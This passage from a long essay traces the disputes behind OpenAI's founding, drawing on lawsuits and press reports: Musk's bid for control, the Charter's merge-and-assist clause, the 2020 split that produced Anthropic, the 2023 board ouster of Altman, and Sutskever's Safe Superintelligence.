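The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and own 50 to 60 percent of it. That range comes from a text between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, though published versions differ on which of them wrote it. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) alleges that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he brought up his children controlling AGI when the founders discussed succession. These are OpenAI's recollections, published during a lawsuit.

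In an email on 13 September, Musk proposed that he would have the right to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold the other three seats on the board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly because he expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, leaving him with a quarter of the votes. However, adding a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have vetoed the newcomers who were supposed to dilute his power.

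Zilis's notes from late August suggest that Brockman and Sutskever would have given Musk nearly full control for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. They insisted on a guarantee that no individual would end up with absolute control of AGI. Brockman also leaned towards equal shares for the founders. When Musk read the notes, he replied that this was very annoying and that Zilis should encourage the two men to start their own company.

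Altman wanted to be chief executive too, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* treats the contest for that job as central to the dispute. His motives are harder to determine than Musk's. Sutskever and Brockman complained to him that his stated reasons for wanting the title kept changing, and asked whether AGI was really his primary motivation. But they credited him with resisting Musk on control when they were ready to give in.

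They made that complaint in a joint email to Musk and Altman on 20 September. They told Musk that his structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, they wrote, so it should not build a company in which he could become a dictator if he chose. They admitted they hadn't pressed the point earlier because they were thinking about their own equity.

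Musk had apparently argued that Sutskever and Brockman's greatest power over him was their ability to leave. They answered that this power would weaken as the company succeeded, because a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it.

Nine minutes after they sent the email, Musk replied that he'd had enough. He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

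OpenAI still needed money for chips. That need explains why all four men had discussed a for-profit company, but not why Musk insisted on owning most of it or why he and Altman both wanted to run it. The negotiations broke down over control, but this could also create a funding problem, because Musk was the largest donor and could withhold his money when he didn't get his way.

The founders considered several ways out over the following months. The reasons for failure in this table come mostly from OpenAI.

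| Proposal | Who favoured it | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit company under Musk's initial control (September 2017) | Musk | Brockman and Sutskever feared that he would never give up control |
| Nonprofit with two more board seats for Musk and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time (October 2017) | Musk | The two doubted that donations would suffice, and Musk would have stayed free to start a competitor |
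| Merger into Tesla (late 2017 to January 2018) | Musk | The team did not want to work at Tesla |
| Sale of digital coins to raise $10 billion (January 2018) | Altman and Brockman, and at first Musk | Safety staff had concerns, and Musk decided that it would destroy OpenAI's credibility |

### Why Musk left

At the end of January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He was also unhappy with how they had managed things and disliked being publicly associated with a lab he had little influence over. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, made a financial argument. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, and Google could easily afford more. If OpenAI kept publishing its work without being able to compete, it might just be helping Google for free. Karpathy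 thought the most promising option was to attach OpenAI to Tesla and pay for the research by selling self-driving cars.

The Tesla plan would have funded OpenAI and settled the dispute over control in Musk's favour. The previous September, Sutskever had already objected to making a possible purchase of the chip company Cerebras through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns. Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead, and argued that its "biggest tool is the moral high ground", which it should protect by trying to remain a nonprofit.

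Musk resigned on 20 February. By OpenAI's account, he told the staff that they should pursue the billions they believed they could raise, and that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, the only place he thought could pay for it. Leaving was much easier for him than for the dissenters Klepper and Thompson describe, because he could test his strategy without founding a new company. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically and found billions of dollars a year.

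Musk was right that OpenAI would need billions of dollars, but wrong to think it could not raise them. In March 2019 the lab created a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control. Altman was already discussing a multibillion-dollar investment.

### The Charter and its promise to stop competing

In April 2018, two months after Musk's departure, OpenAI published a charter. Altman had sent Musk the draft, and Musk had replied that it sounded fine. In the draft, OpenAI said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and that it would avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also said that it expected to need substantial resources, had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, and would probably publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. Sutskever had made the last point to Musk privately two years earlier.

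The Charter's most unusual passage is the merge-and-assist clause. In the draft, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

The clause was meant to prevent a late-stage race that left no time for precautions. If the leading lab trusts its closest rival to join it, it can slow down without fear of being overtaken. Brockman had expressed the same idea in January, writing that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race".

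But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI, and would settle the details case by case. In 2018 DeepMind was the rival most likely to get there first, and OpenAI's founders had started their lab because they didn't trust DeepMind or its owner with AGI. The clause was most credible for a friendly competitor, but none existed yet, and it is hard to see the founders declaring DeepMind value-aligned and handing over their work.

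OpenAI restated the promise when it took outside investment. In its draft announcement of the capped-profit company, preserved in *OpenAI Email Archives*, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received reduced payouts or none. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has never invoked the clause. It has competed with Anthropic, whose founders present their company as the more safety-conscious lab, since Anthropic began selling products.

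### What Musk was promised

In October 2022 Musk texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion. He wrote that he had provided nearly all of its early funding and added, "This is a bait and switch". In a later court filing, as OpenAI quotes it, he argued that he had insisted any new entity must support the nonprofit's mission, while his co-founders secretly planned a for-profit without him.

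In his private journal in November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (a public benefit corporation). He did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie". He expected a nasty fight in which Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

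OpenAI replies that Musk agreed to a for-profit in 2017 and walked away because he couldn't control it. It says the journal shows two men deciding not to make a promise they might break. It also says that the two men never accepted Musk's terms and that Zilis knew they preferred a for-profit.

Musk can't plausibly claim that he expected OpenAI to remain purely a nonprofit. On 15 September 2017, his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation as OpenAI's proposed new form. According to OpenAI's notes of a call that month, Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" with a company's legal structure. His filing quotes that phrase but omits the question it came from.

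OpenAI's version leaves things out as well. When Musk agreed to a for-profit, he expected to control it at the start. Two days after the talks collapsed, Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they'd stay. Musk had some reason to believe the matter was settled, but six weeks later Brockman wrote in his journal that it wasn't.

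By 2019, though, Musk knew what OpenAI was doing. Zilis had told him in the spring of 2018 that Altman was working on an investment with capped returns, and Altman sent him the announcement of the new company before publishing it. In the surviving messages, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. When Musk complained in 2022, Altman agreed that "this feels bad" and said that OpenAI had seen no other way to raise the money and that Musk could still have the equity he had turned down.

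## The 2020 split at OpenAI that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI from Google in mid-2016, after turning down Brockman's invitation to join the founding team. By 2020 he was vice president of research, and his team had built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. That December he and six colleagues resigned to start Anthropic.

Two journalists have reconstructed the quarrel in detail. Keach Hagey, a biographer of Altman, published her account in The Wall Street Journal in March 2026, and the Greek newspaper To Vima reprinted it. Kevin Roose published his in The Atlantic that September, shortly before his book *The AGI Chronicles* came out. Two Chinese articles, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* and 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), summarize Roose's findings at length.

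Hagey's account starts in early 2016, in a San Francisco house that Amodei shared with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism. Brockman, a friend of Daniela's, argued there that AI developers had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the most bullish forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman later decided that this conversation showed the basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. He may be reading too much into it, since Amodei has become one of the most outspoken people on what AI could do to society.

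### The dismissals and the Countries Plan

Universe, an early OpenAI project to train AI programs to play games and use computers as people do, was failing in 2017. Musk, who still provided most of OpenAI's funding, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing each employee's important contributions. OpenAI then dismissed between 10 and 20 percent of its 60 employees, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel.

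That autumn, as the founders' talks with Musk were collapsing, Amodei hired an adviser on ethics and policy. The adviser suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the AI companies, then act as a link between them and the US government, and eventually help bring about international control of advanced AI. According to Hagey, Brockman saw this as a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which governments, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, so as not to upset the world order. Those powers include Russia and China. Amodei considered the idea close to treason and thought about quitting.

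Roose's account relies on five people who knew of the scheme, which staff called the "Countries Plan". As 龙 summarises it, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an auction in which the United States and other major powers would bid for rights to OpenAI's future technology. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from any private company, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money to build it. 量子位 describes an earlier, milder stage of the plan, in which an alliance of countries would develop AGI together and share the benefits and risks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) also names the United States, China and Russia as the countries involved.

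In December 2017 Amodei emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to object that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also investigated the plan in an April 2026 New Yorker article. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, they found that Brockman came up with it after the adviser's more cooperative proposal didn't impress him. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* reports their finding that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about resigning.

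OpenAI denies that it ever considered selling AGI to any country. It told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international collaborative project, and it gave The New Yorker a similar answer about encouraging nations to cooperate. Part of this disagreement may be over wording, because a company could auction early access to a technology and still say it had not sold the technology.

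Amodei's email is the best evidence, since he wrote it at the time and sent it to the people he was criticising. It makes it very likely that someone proposed something of the sort. But it doesn't show how serious the executives were, and the journalists disagree about that. Hagey writes that the idea circulated only briefly. Roose writes that the executives shelved it when Microsoft became involved, and Microsoft did not invest until July 2019. Hagey's shorter timescale seems more likely, because by January 2018 Altman and Brockman were already promoting a different scheme, the sale of digital coins.

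### Altman's two promises

After Musk left in early 2018, Altman and Amodei met and agreed that the dismissals had made the staff lose confidence in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if those two were not in charge, and Altman promised that they wouldn't be.

Later, in a meeting about reporting lines, Brockman mentioned that Altman had also promised him and Sutskever the right to remove Altman if they became unhappy with his performance. Amodei had wanted to be free of the two men's authority, but being able to dismiss Altman would have given them a great deal of authority over Amodei's boss. Altman could technically have kept both promises, since people can have the power to remove a chief executive without running the company. The episode fits the common complaint that Altman tells different people different things.

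### Brockman and the language project

The researcher Alec Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT models, and Brockman wanted to work on them. Dario Amodei, then research director, wanted to keep him off the project. Brockman appealed to Altman, who lobbied Dario on his behalf. Daniela Amodei, whom Brockman had recruited to OpenAI, was leading the project with Radford. She told Brockman that he could not join, and when Altman asked whether they could make it work, she offered to step down instead.

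At a staff meeting, Amodei then listed his reasons for excluding Brockman. Hagey reports only one of them, that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified to be used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave in.

Amodei also felt that he got too little credit. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that it was for a meeting with Barack Obama that he had heard nothing about. He was annoyed again when Brockman, who had contributed less to OpenAI's charter than he had, discussed it on a podcast. In 2019 Amodei asked to be promoted to vice president of research. Altman agreed, and told the board in November that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

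### Microsoft and the right to merge

Amodei's most substantive dispute with Altman concerned the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival that was close to AGI. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker investigation, reports that protecting this clause was Amodei's top safety demand when OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019.

The most likely way for OpenAI to keep its promise to leave the race was to let the other project acquire it. If Microsoft could block an acquisition, an investor with good reason to continue the race could stop OpenAI from keeping that promise. Amodei therefore wanted the contract to rule out a Microsoft veto. According to Roose, Altman told Amodei that Microsoft had refused. Amodei came to believe that Altman had either conceded the point to close the deal or never raised it, and had then lied to him. Altman says he does not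 remember the dispute.

The contract could show whether Microsoft got a veto, but not what Altman had told Amodei or Microsoft's negotiators. Whoever was right, the deal left OpenAI's most unusual safety promise weaker than Amodei thought necessary.

By this time Amodei was keeping a record of occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. During the private test of GPT-3 in 2020, he asked which customers had access. Altman sent him a list of approved names, and Amodei later claimed to have found a longer one that Altman had not mentioned. The first list may have been out of date. 量子位 adds that Amodei suspected managers of bypassing OpenAI's review process for the sake of sales. That year Altman also proposed giving early access to the rapper Kanye West, who had recently posted a video in which he appeared to urinate on a Grammy award. Jack Clark, the head of policy and later an Anthropic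 co-founder, blocked the proposal.

In 2019 Amodei wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could override it. He thought about moving to DeepMind. Jared Kaplan, a physics professor who worked on OpenAI's scaling laws, suggested that he take the people who cared about safety and start a company.

### "The Divorce"

A few months after Amodei's promotion, Altman called him and his sister, Daniela, into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, so Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him.

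By March 2020 the executives were getting on so badly that Altman asked them to review one another in writing. Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucratic procedures to get her own way. Altman had read the review beforehand and called it "tough but fair". She rebutted it point by point, and the argument became so heated that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

The Amodeis were by then gathering allies in private Slack channels, where they used safety jargon that outsiders found hard to follow. A former colleague told Roose that Dario Amodei would declare a course of action morally right and use safety as a shortcut to winning the argument. According to 量子位, some managers suspected that he was using safety to gain control over decisions. He suspected that they would drop any safety measure that got in the way of revenue.

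Late in 2020, Amodei gave Altman his conditions for staying at OpenAI, which Hagey and Roose report differently. In Hagey's account, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and Amodei said that he would stay only if he reported directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. In Roose's account, Amodei's main demand was that the safety team be able to veto new products. Amodei expected Altman to refuse and hoped to push him into a compromise.

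Both accounts could be accurate. A veto can be described as a safety measure, but it would also have made Amodei one of the most powerful people at OpenAI. Direct access to the board, which can be described as a bid for status, would have let him warn the board without going through a chief executive he distrusted.

During the talks, the seven future founders used a secret Slack channel named "BATNA", a business school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". They discussed which researchers to recruit, where to find money and how many processors they would need. Once it was clear Altman would not meet their terms, they hired lawyers, and Daniela Amodei led the negotiations over what both sides called "the Divorce".

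The departing group won the right to recruit OpenAI staff for a few weeks, but then could not recruit any for a year. It could also take some internal research documents. Each side promised not to disparage the other in public, so the founders' early public statements are a poor guide to what they thought of Altman.

Amodei announced the departures at a video meeting of the whole company in December. After Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, OpenAI removed the seven founders from the meeting, closed their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops. A few hours later they met by video to plan the new company. Their first choice of name was Sparrow Systems, but someone already owned the web address. The name came from a fable by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about sparrows who look for an owl to help them before they know how to control one. By Hagey's count, the siblings and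 nearly a dozen other employees had left OpenAI within weeks.

### Market companies and public-good companies

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. A "market" company expects to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. He put OpenAI in this group. A "public-good" company does safety research and works on the dangers and opportunities that AGI will bring. He thought the ideal was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market.

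The memo is better evidence of Amodei's beliefs than anything he has said since to customers or investors. But he was about to start a competitor, so he had a reason to emphasize the contrast. OpenAI could have objected to the label, because a nonprofit still controlled the company and had capped its investors' returns.

It's unclear what the percentages measure. They might refer to money, staff, or how much weight each aim should have in a decision. If they refer to money, a company that spends $100 million a year would put $75 million into public-good work and $25 million into products. Each dollar spent on products would then have to bring in four, unless donors or investors covered the gap. If the percentages describe priorities, a company could spend nearly everything on training and selling models and still say it was following the memo, as long as it believed the models served its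 safety work.

The first reading fits the company the founders were planning. In 2021 Amodei imagined a research lab of about 50 people and thought that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly that much on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Patient donors might have supported 50 researchers, but nobody was likely to give away $10 billion, so the plan already created some of the financial pressure that had pushed OpenAI towards Microsoft.

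### What the accounts rest on

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) came out before the other three histories. She interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff. Farrow and Marantz had internal documents and more than 100 interviews, according to The Trichordist's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*.

| Account | Evidence | Main explanation of the split |
|---|---|---|
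| Hao, *Empire of AI* (2025) | Interviews, correspondence and documents | Disagreement about catastrophic risk, made worse by distrust of Altman |
| Hagey, The Wall Street Journal (March 2026) | Interviews with current and former staff of both companies and people close to their leaders | Safety, plus old grievances over power and credit |
| Farrow and Marantz, The New Yorker (April 2026) | Internal documents, including Amodei's notes, and over 100 interviews | Altman's honesty |
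| Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* (October 2026) | Over 150 interviews, internal emails and chat messages | Amodei's loss of trust in Altman and Brockman |
| Amodei's own statements | His memory and his notes | The need for safety work alongside larger models |

These accounts support one another less than a reader might expect from their number, because only a few people witnessed most of these events, and several of them have probably spoken to more than one journalist. Amodei's notes are valuable because he made them at the time, but he was collecting evidence against Altman and had no reason to write down the occasions when Altman was honest with him.

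The witnesses also had much at stake in 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Hagey reports that Amodei was comparing the lawsuit between Musk and Altman to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and promoting Anthropic as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. According to 龙, OpenAI employees privately called the Amodeis power-hungry and accused them of showing off their virtue.

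The accounts conflict most clearly over money. Contrary Research quotes a press report that traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment, and adds that Clark and the researcher Chris Olah, another co-founder, worried about "industrial capture". Roose similarly reports that Amodei saw the decision to commercialise as a betrayal of OpenAI's original promise to be free of the need for financial return. But Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that he had not left over the Microsoft deal or because he opposed commercialisation. He pointed out that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3, and said the disagreement was about how to do it.

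His denial fits the dispute over the merge-and-assist clause, in which he tried to change the terms of Microsoft's investment rather than prevent it. It also fits the memo, which reserves a quarter of the ideal company for the market. He wrote the memo before he ran a very large business, though the denial is convenient for him now that he does. Other members of the group may have objected to commercialisation more strongly than he did.

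### Safety, distrust, or power

Hao gives the most direct version of the safety explanation, which is that Anthropic's founders fundamentally disagreed with Altman about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. That disagreement explains the merge-and-assist dispute, the worry about who had access to GPT-3 and the demand for a veto over products. It also partly explains Amodei's reaction to the Countries Plan, although he objected as much to the governments that might acquire AGI as to the chance of it escaping control.

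Safety concerns explain little of the rest. The 2017 dismissals upset Amodei because he thought them cruel. There is no obvious safety reason for wanting to meet Obama or to get as much publicity as Brockman. The reported argument over Brockman was about who could work with whom, although Amodei did consider him reckless, and one could argue that keeping him away from a powerful technology was a precaution.

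Distrust explains more of what happened, including the anger over Altman's conflicting promises, the customer lists, the contract with Microsoft, the confrontation in the conference room and Amodei's wish to report to the board. VandeHei, summarising Roose, finds it unclear whether the reckless competitor Amodei wants to beat is China or Altman. This explanation also has some support from the other side. Sutskever, who had backed the Countries Plan, later compiled memos accusing Altman of a pattern of misleading people. Much of his material came second-hand from another executive, so it doesn't confirm any of Amodei's specific complaints.

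Distrust alone does not explain why the split came in 2020. Amodei had reasons to doubt Altman by 2018, yet he stayed for more than two years and accepted a promotion from him. Distrust also does not explain what kind of company he would want to start.

The evidence that power and credit drove the split is strongest in the episodes involving Brockman. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Hagey found plenty of support for the official explanation, safety, but also power struggles and a constant feeling of being overlooked. Power and credit explain the fight over the language project, the complaints about the podcast and the slides, the terms of the 2019 promotion, and much of the bitterness in the peer reviews.

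They don't explain why Amodei would leave when he was winning. He had kept Brockman off the language project, won the title he asked for and led the work on the most impressive model in the field. Someone who mainly wanted power could still have preferred to run his own company. But in 2019 Amodei was considering DeepMind, where he would have worked under Hassabis at a lab Google owned. That would have been an odd choice for someone who mainly wanted control, or who couldn't bear to work for a business. It makes more sense if he most wanted to get away from Altman and Brockman.

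The most plausible explanation combines disagreement over safety with distrust. Colleagues who disagree about risk can usually compromise, for example by releasing a product with extra testing, but the more cautious side then has to trust the chief executive to keep the agreement. Amodei had stopped believing Altman's assurances, so a compromise was of little use to him unless he could enforce it himself, for example through a veto or direct access to the board. The struggle over credit made everyone angrier and probably hastened the split, but it seems less likely to have led to a new company by itself.

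This explanation fits Amodei better than the other six founders, whose reasons are much less public. Some may have shared his opinion of Altman, and others may simply have wanted to keep working with Amodei and one another.

### The people who scaled GPT

Critics in the AI safety movement object that Anthropic's founders did as much as anyone to speed up the race they said they feared. In 2017 Amodei wrote a 26-page internal paper, known as the "Big Blob of Compute", which argued that machine intelligence depends mainly on scale. According to 龙, it helped turn OpenAI towards large language models. He then led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Kaplan led the research on scaling laws, and Tom Brown, another co-founder of Anthropic, was the first author of the GPT-3 paper.

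Amodei replies that his group never thought scaling was wrong. In an explanation quoted by Contrary Research, he says a group within OpenAI came out of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 believing that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scale was not enough without work on safety. On this view, GPT-3 made the danger urgent and showed that safety researchers needed access to the largest models. Hao describes Amodei's position as speeding up AI development while holding back adoption. She also notes that the scaling laws began as a safety project.

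The reply answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well. If Amodei wanted to build large models quickly and release them carefully, he could object to Altman's handling of GPT-3 customers without regretting GPT-3. But then the founders can't claim they left because OpenAI was building too fast. Their disagreement was about who should control the models and how to release them.

It does not answer the objection about the race. GPT-3 showed other companies what scale could do, whatever its builders intended, and a lab can't easily keep development separate from adoption when it needs customers to pay for its next model. The founders' defence depends on the premise that someone else would soon have done the same work. That is quite likely, since Google had the computing power and many of the necessary researchers, but even a year or two of delay might have been valuable to people who thought safety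 research was behind. 龙 reports that Daniela Amodei has admitted to a related worry, that Anthropic might accidentally make things worse and might not understand safety as well as it thinks.

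## Labs founded since 2023, with and without a dispute

Distrust of Altman caused a second crisis at OpenAI three years after the Amodei group left, and this time his critics had the legal power to remove him. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed him as chief executive. They were Sutskever, by then the chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman returned five days later, after employees protested.

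### The directors' reasons

The directors announced only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Most of the detail came out later, much of it through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026.

Toner testified that a starting point was Sutskever contacting her to confide his concerns, according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. RTÉ reports that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman for the directors. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he discussed the matter with the three independent directors, and D'Angelo or all three of them then asked him for supporting screenshots. RTÉ's report and the deposition can both be right if Sutskever was already collecting material when the directors asked for it. The first page of the resulting memo accused Altman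 of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had similar complaints about Altman. She testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Amodei had made much the same complaint about Altman's promises in 2018.

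Toner gave more specific reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. At the trial, Altman called himself honest and trustworthy, attributed the trouble to "misunderstandings" and said he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

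Accounts still differ on whether the dispute between Sutskever and Altman was over values. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes an ideological conflict, in which Sutskever wanted a cautious nonprofit and Altman wanted a profitable company. Sun argues in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (2025) that it was a failure of governance and had nothing to do with ideology.

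The record fits Sun's version better. According to Brockman's 2017 journal, Sutskever wanted a public benefit corporation, and ABC7 News reported that Sutskever said at the trial that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure". By then he had a stake of about $7 billion in the for-profit company, so he was not a neutral witness on that point. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's next board hired to review the affair, found a breakdown of trust and no concern about product safety or the pace of development, though OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

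Sun's version leaves out the connection between honesty and safety. Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes Sutskever as saying Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI". The nonprofit board existed to ensure that OpenAI built AGI for everyone's benefit, and it could hardly do that if the chief executive misinformed it. A director who cared only about safety would therefore have had good reason to dismiss Altman for dishonesty, even without objecting to any particular product.

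### How the staff reversed the decision

The directors made Murati interim chief executive, but she soon began working to bring Altman back. Fortune (2026) quotes a text exchange in which Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

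Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Early Monday, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Sutskever also signed and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

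On Tuesday night the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board, and D'Angelo stayed as a director alongside two newcomers, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

The directors had acted within their powers, and neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote. But OpenAI's value lay mostly in its employees' knowledge and Microsoft's computing power, and both could go elsewhere. In terms of Klepper and Thompson's model, Nadella's offer removed almost every obstacle to leaving. In Hirschman's terms, the letter was voice backed by an unusually credible threat of exit.

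The threat also grew stronger as more people signed. An employee who left alone would have given up valuable shares, and OpenAI was then arranging a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Once most colleagues had signed, those shares were likely to lose most of their value whether or not any one person stayed. Signing became the financially safe choice, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what employees thought of Altman's honesty. Many also had little evidence for judging it, because the directors would not give examples. Hagey has reported that the directors kept quiet partly to avoid exposing Murati as a source.

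In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that their power to leave would weaken as the company came closer to AGI. Six years later OpenAI was much closer, and its employees forced out most of the board by threatening to leave. But Sutskever and Brockman's argument was about two people, and OpenAI could probably have survived losing any two of the employees who signed the letter.

### The approach to Anthropic

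That same weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and Sun reports that Dario Amodei would have become chief executive. Sutskever testified that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" about the idea, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Marketing AI Institute reports that the talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called practical obstacles, and suspects these were the two companies' agreements with their investors.

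Sutskever said that the other directors supported a merger much more than he did, and that Toner had suggested it. Toner replied publicly that this was false. She said that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic, and she disputed his recollection that the others favoured merging. Both were recalling a chaotic weekend and had reasons to distance themselves from an idea that most of OpenAI's staff would have hated.

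The proposal resembles the promise in OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause. But nobody has produced evidence that the directors relied on that promise, and they were also hurrying to find a chief executive. A merger would have put OpenAI under the man who had left because he couldn't work with its leaders. It might also have led staff to leave for Microsoft sooner.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross, an investor, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Sutskever told Bloomberg that a safe superintelligence would be the company's first product and that SSI would "not do anything else up until then". The founders said this would shield their work from short-term commercial pressure.

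Sutskever's dispute with Altman is well documented, but its connection to SSI is partly an inference. He has not publicly said that he founded SSI because of what happened in 2023. When he left OpenAI, he said he was confident that it would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. Such farewells are often diplomatic, though, and SSI's promise reads like a criticism of a lab that had become a product business.

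SSI has already loosened its promise to release nothing before superintelligence. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier, because superintelligence could take a long time and because people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. This is a respectable argument about safety, though it also makes it easier for SSI to sell something. OpenAI has long used a version of it to justify releasing its models gradually.

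SSI still had no product or revenue when Nvidia bought a stake in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). The company was valued at $32 billion. SSI announced that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year because its research was now "worth scaling". Nvidia and SSI called the investment substantial but gave no figure. Globes puts it at about $5 billion.

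Globes reports that SSI had raised $7 billion by late August and employed just over 50 people. It also reports that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, the kind of pressure he had promised to keep out. One of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, said that SSI would launch its first language model within days. Launching it would break the company's original promise unless the model were superintelligent.

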